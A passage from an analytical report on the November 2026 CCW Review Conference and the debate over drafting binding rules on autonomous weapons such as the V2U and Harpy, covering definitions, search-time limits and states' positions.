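How the proposed rules would apply to the V2U depends on facts that Ukraine has not established. If the drones over Velykyi Burluk were programmed to attack people at a market, they would fall under the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, although deliberately attacking civilians is already illegal with any weapon. If they were programmed to attack lorries, the ICRC's proposed limit on objects would probably prohibit the attack, because only military models of lorry are military by nature.

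### Why existing missiles make drafting hard

Dozens of navies own anti-ship missiles that search for their targets, and few of their governments would join a treaty that made them give these up. If the treaty's definition covered every weapon that can detect and strike something without further human input, it would include many of these missiles. Drafters could avoid that by exempting any weapon whose target criteria people entered beforehand. But the crew of a Harpy also enter criteria beforehand, so this would exempt the weapons that worry treaty supporters most.

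The December draft ruled out such an exemption, stating that a weapon could still qualify as autonomous even if an operator set the parameters of its targets. The September text kept this idea and added the exception for specific targets and groups. For a missile sent against a selected tank formation, the result is close to that of US Directive 3000.09 and probably the opposite of the ICRC's. Unlike the directive, the September text does not depend on what people intend the weapon to do.

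The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* describes the ability to select a target as the core of the definition of autonomous weapons, because it separates them from weapons that only strike what a person picked out beforehand. It notes that the group debated for two years whether to add "identify" to "select" and "engage", but gave little attention to what selecting a target means. Each added verb can narrow the definition, since a weapon must do everything on the list to meet it.

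The word "lethal" caused a similar dispute. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine and the United States wanted to keep it because it was in the group's mandate. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Switzerland and others replied that the law of armed conflict does not classify weapons by whether they kill. A Harpy that destroys an unattended antenna, for example, may kill nobody. The December draft kept the word but provided that a weapon is not excluded from the definition merely because forces can use it without loss of life.

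A treaty could instead set a maximum search time. The Exocets that sank Atlantic Conveyor switched on their radars about five miles (8 kilometres) from the carrier's earlier position. At 300 metres per second, a missile covers that distance in about 27 seconds. A Harpy NG can stay in the air for up to nine hours, about 1,200 times as long. A ten-minute limit would still allow anti-ship missiles and sensor-fuzed shells but would stop a Harpy from loitering for hours. The limit would have to apply to search time, not flight time, because a Tomahawk may fly for two hours towards fixed coordinates without selecting a target.

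The 2008 cluster munitions treaty shows that states can agree on specific numerical limits. But a single time limit would suit autonomous weapons poorly, because how long a weapon can acceptably search depends heavily on where it is used. The September text avoids this problem by calling for appropriate limits without giving a figure, which leaves each force to judge its own settings.

An exemption for weapons already in service would cover the missiles that states own now. It would also cover the V2U, which entered service before any treaty, and reward states that deployed such weapons early.

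### The Seventh Review Conference

The expert group could only recommend, so the decision about a treaty fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in November 2026. Political support for negotiations had grown by then. On 29 October, a UN General Assembly committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW's parties to start negotiations. Russia, the United States, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞.

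The parties arrived with very different plans. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, had circulated a compromise, which Løvold (2026) describes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

| Plan | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
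| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Decision of the conference | An instrument whose legal form remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference opened on 16 November and nearly failed that day, when Russia objected to the agenda. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR, Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally.

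The wording grew weaker through the last night, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). On Friday afternoon the screen showed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. Later versions combined binding and non-binding provisions. At about two in the morning, the group's task in the draft was to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold openly supports a treaty, and some of this account rests on what delegates said in the corridors, but its description of the final wording agrees with other reports.

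The final document, which the parties adopted early on 21 November, requires the expert group to draw up an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028. The group will consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help states follow it, and whether they need to codify or develop that law. It will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The group will hold its first session from 1 to 5 March 2027 and report to the parties' meeting in 2028.

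This mandate goes further than the group's previous task of collecting elements that an instrument might contain, but it does not extend to negotiating a binding treaty. The conference endorsed those elements, so the new work can start from the September text. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the decision a "significant step forward". But the group also has to agree on its recommendation by consensus, so Russia or the United States can stop it from recommending a binding protocol in 2028.

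The number of states in favour depends on what counts as support. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating binding rules, 70 of them parties to the CCW. During the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign published a higher figure in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes those 98 as states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, which is a looser test. The 163 votes at the UN are even weaker evidence of support for a treaty, because a state can back talks without accepting binding rules.

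### The reasons for and against binding rules

The United States argued in a paper of 4 November, summarised by 日本時事新聞, that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology and military practice changed, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

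Some functions of these munitions could plausibly protect civilians. For example, a munition that recognises a school bus and breaks off its attack is better than one that cannot. But the published hit rates from Ukraine do not show that munitions without data links make fewer mistakes. A treaty could permit functions that protect civilians while limiting long searches for targets.

Russia's delegation told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its reason was that the law of armed conflict already applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence. It accepted that human control was important but wanted each state to choose what form it should take. A state could then treat the settings entered before launch as sufficient control over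 any munition.

Russia and the United States are right that existing law applies, but Russia's argument is less convincing where lawyers disagree about what that law requires, such as how long before a strike people may make their judgements. Austria told the same meeting that states needed legal clarity and that many separate national interpretations could undermine the law. A binding text could at least settle whether a crew may rely on a decision made hours earlier. The September text does not settle this, so treaty supporters would need wording that the group has so far failed to agree on.

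The seven states that pushed for a quick treaty wanted to resolve the remaining disputes during negotiations instead of holding another round of discussions. They lost that argument in Geneva, and several states that wanted binding rules softened their positions in the final hours. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that these states feared leaving with nothing.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey had also resisted a binding text. France preferred a document with binding and non-binding parts. Israel and Turkey make munitions that binding rules might restrict, though that alone does not prove why they objected. In September, Turkey's delegate asked for assurance that nothing in the report would affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities.

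Ukraine's view of a binding treaty is harder to establish. It wanted to keep the word "lethal". Jamming and a shortage of soldiers give it reasons to be wary of limits on the drones it is testing. If Ukraine joined a protocol and Russia did not, only Ukraine would have to obey it. But Ukrainian civilians would benefit from any rule Russia accepted, since the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia appear to be the kind of weapon a treaty would restrict.

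日本時事新聞 similarly argued that a protocol without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would bind Japan but leave its neighbours' weapons unregulated. This is a serious argument for keeping the major powers in the talks, but it also gives each of them a reason to delay. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons had 111 parties by May 2026. States adopted it before armies had begun to use such lasers, but armies already use munitions that search for targets.

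The ICRC said after the conference that it regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It wants a treaty soon because artificial intelligence may act outside the control of its developers and users. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said that armies were already using autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield and that delay put civilians at risk. The argument for urgency is strong for munitions without a data link, because cheap computers and cameras let a force build thousands of them before the expert group reports in 2028.

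Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to seek rules outside the CCW. States did this with cluster munitions, and their treaty did not need the consent of Russia or the United States, neither of which has joined. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could include the ICRC's ban on targeting people and require supervision or strict limits on searching. It would bind the states that joined and might make these munitions harder for others to sell or defend, but it would not oblige Russia to change how it uses the V2U.
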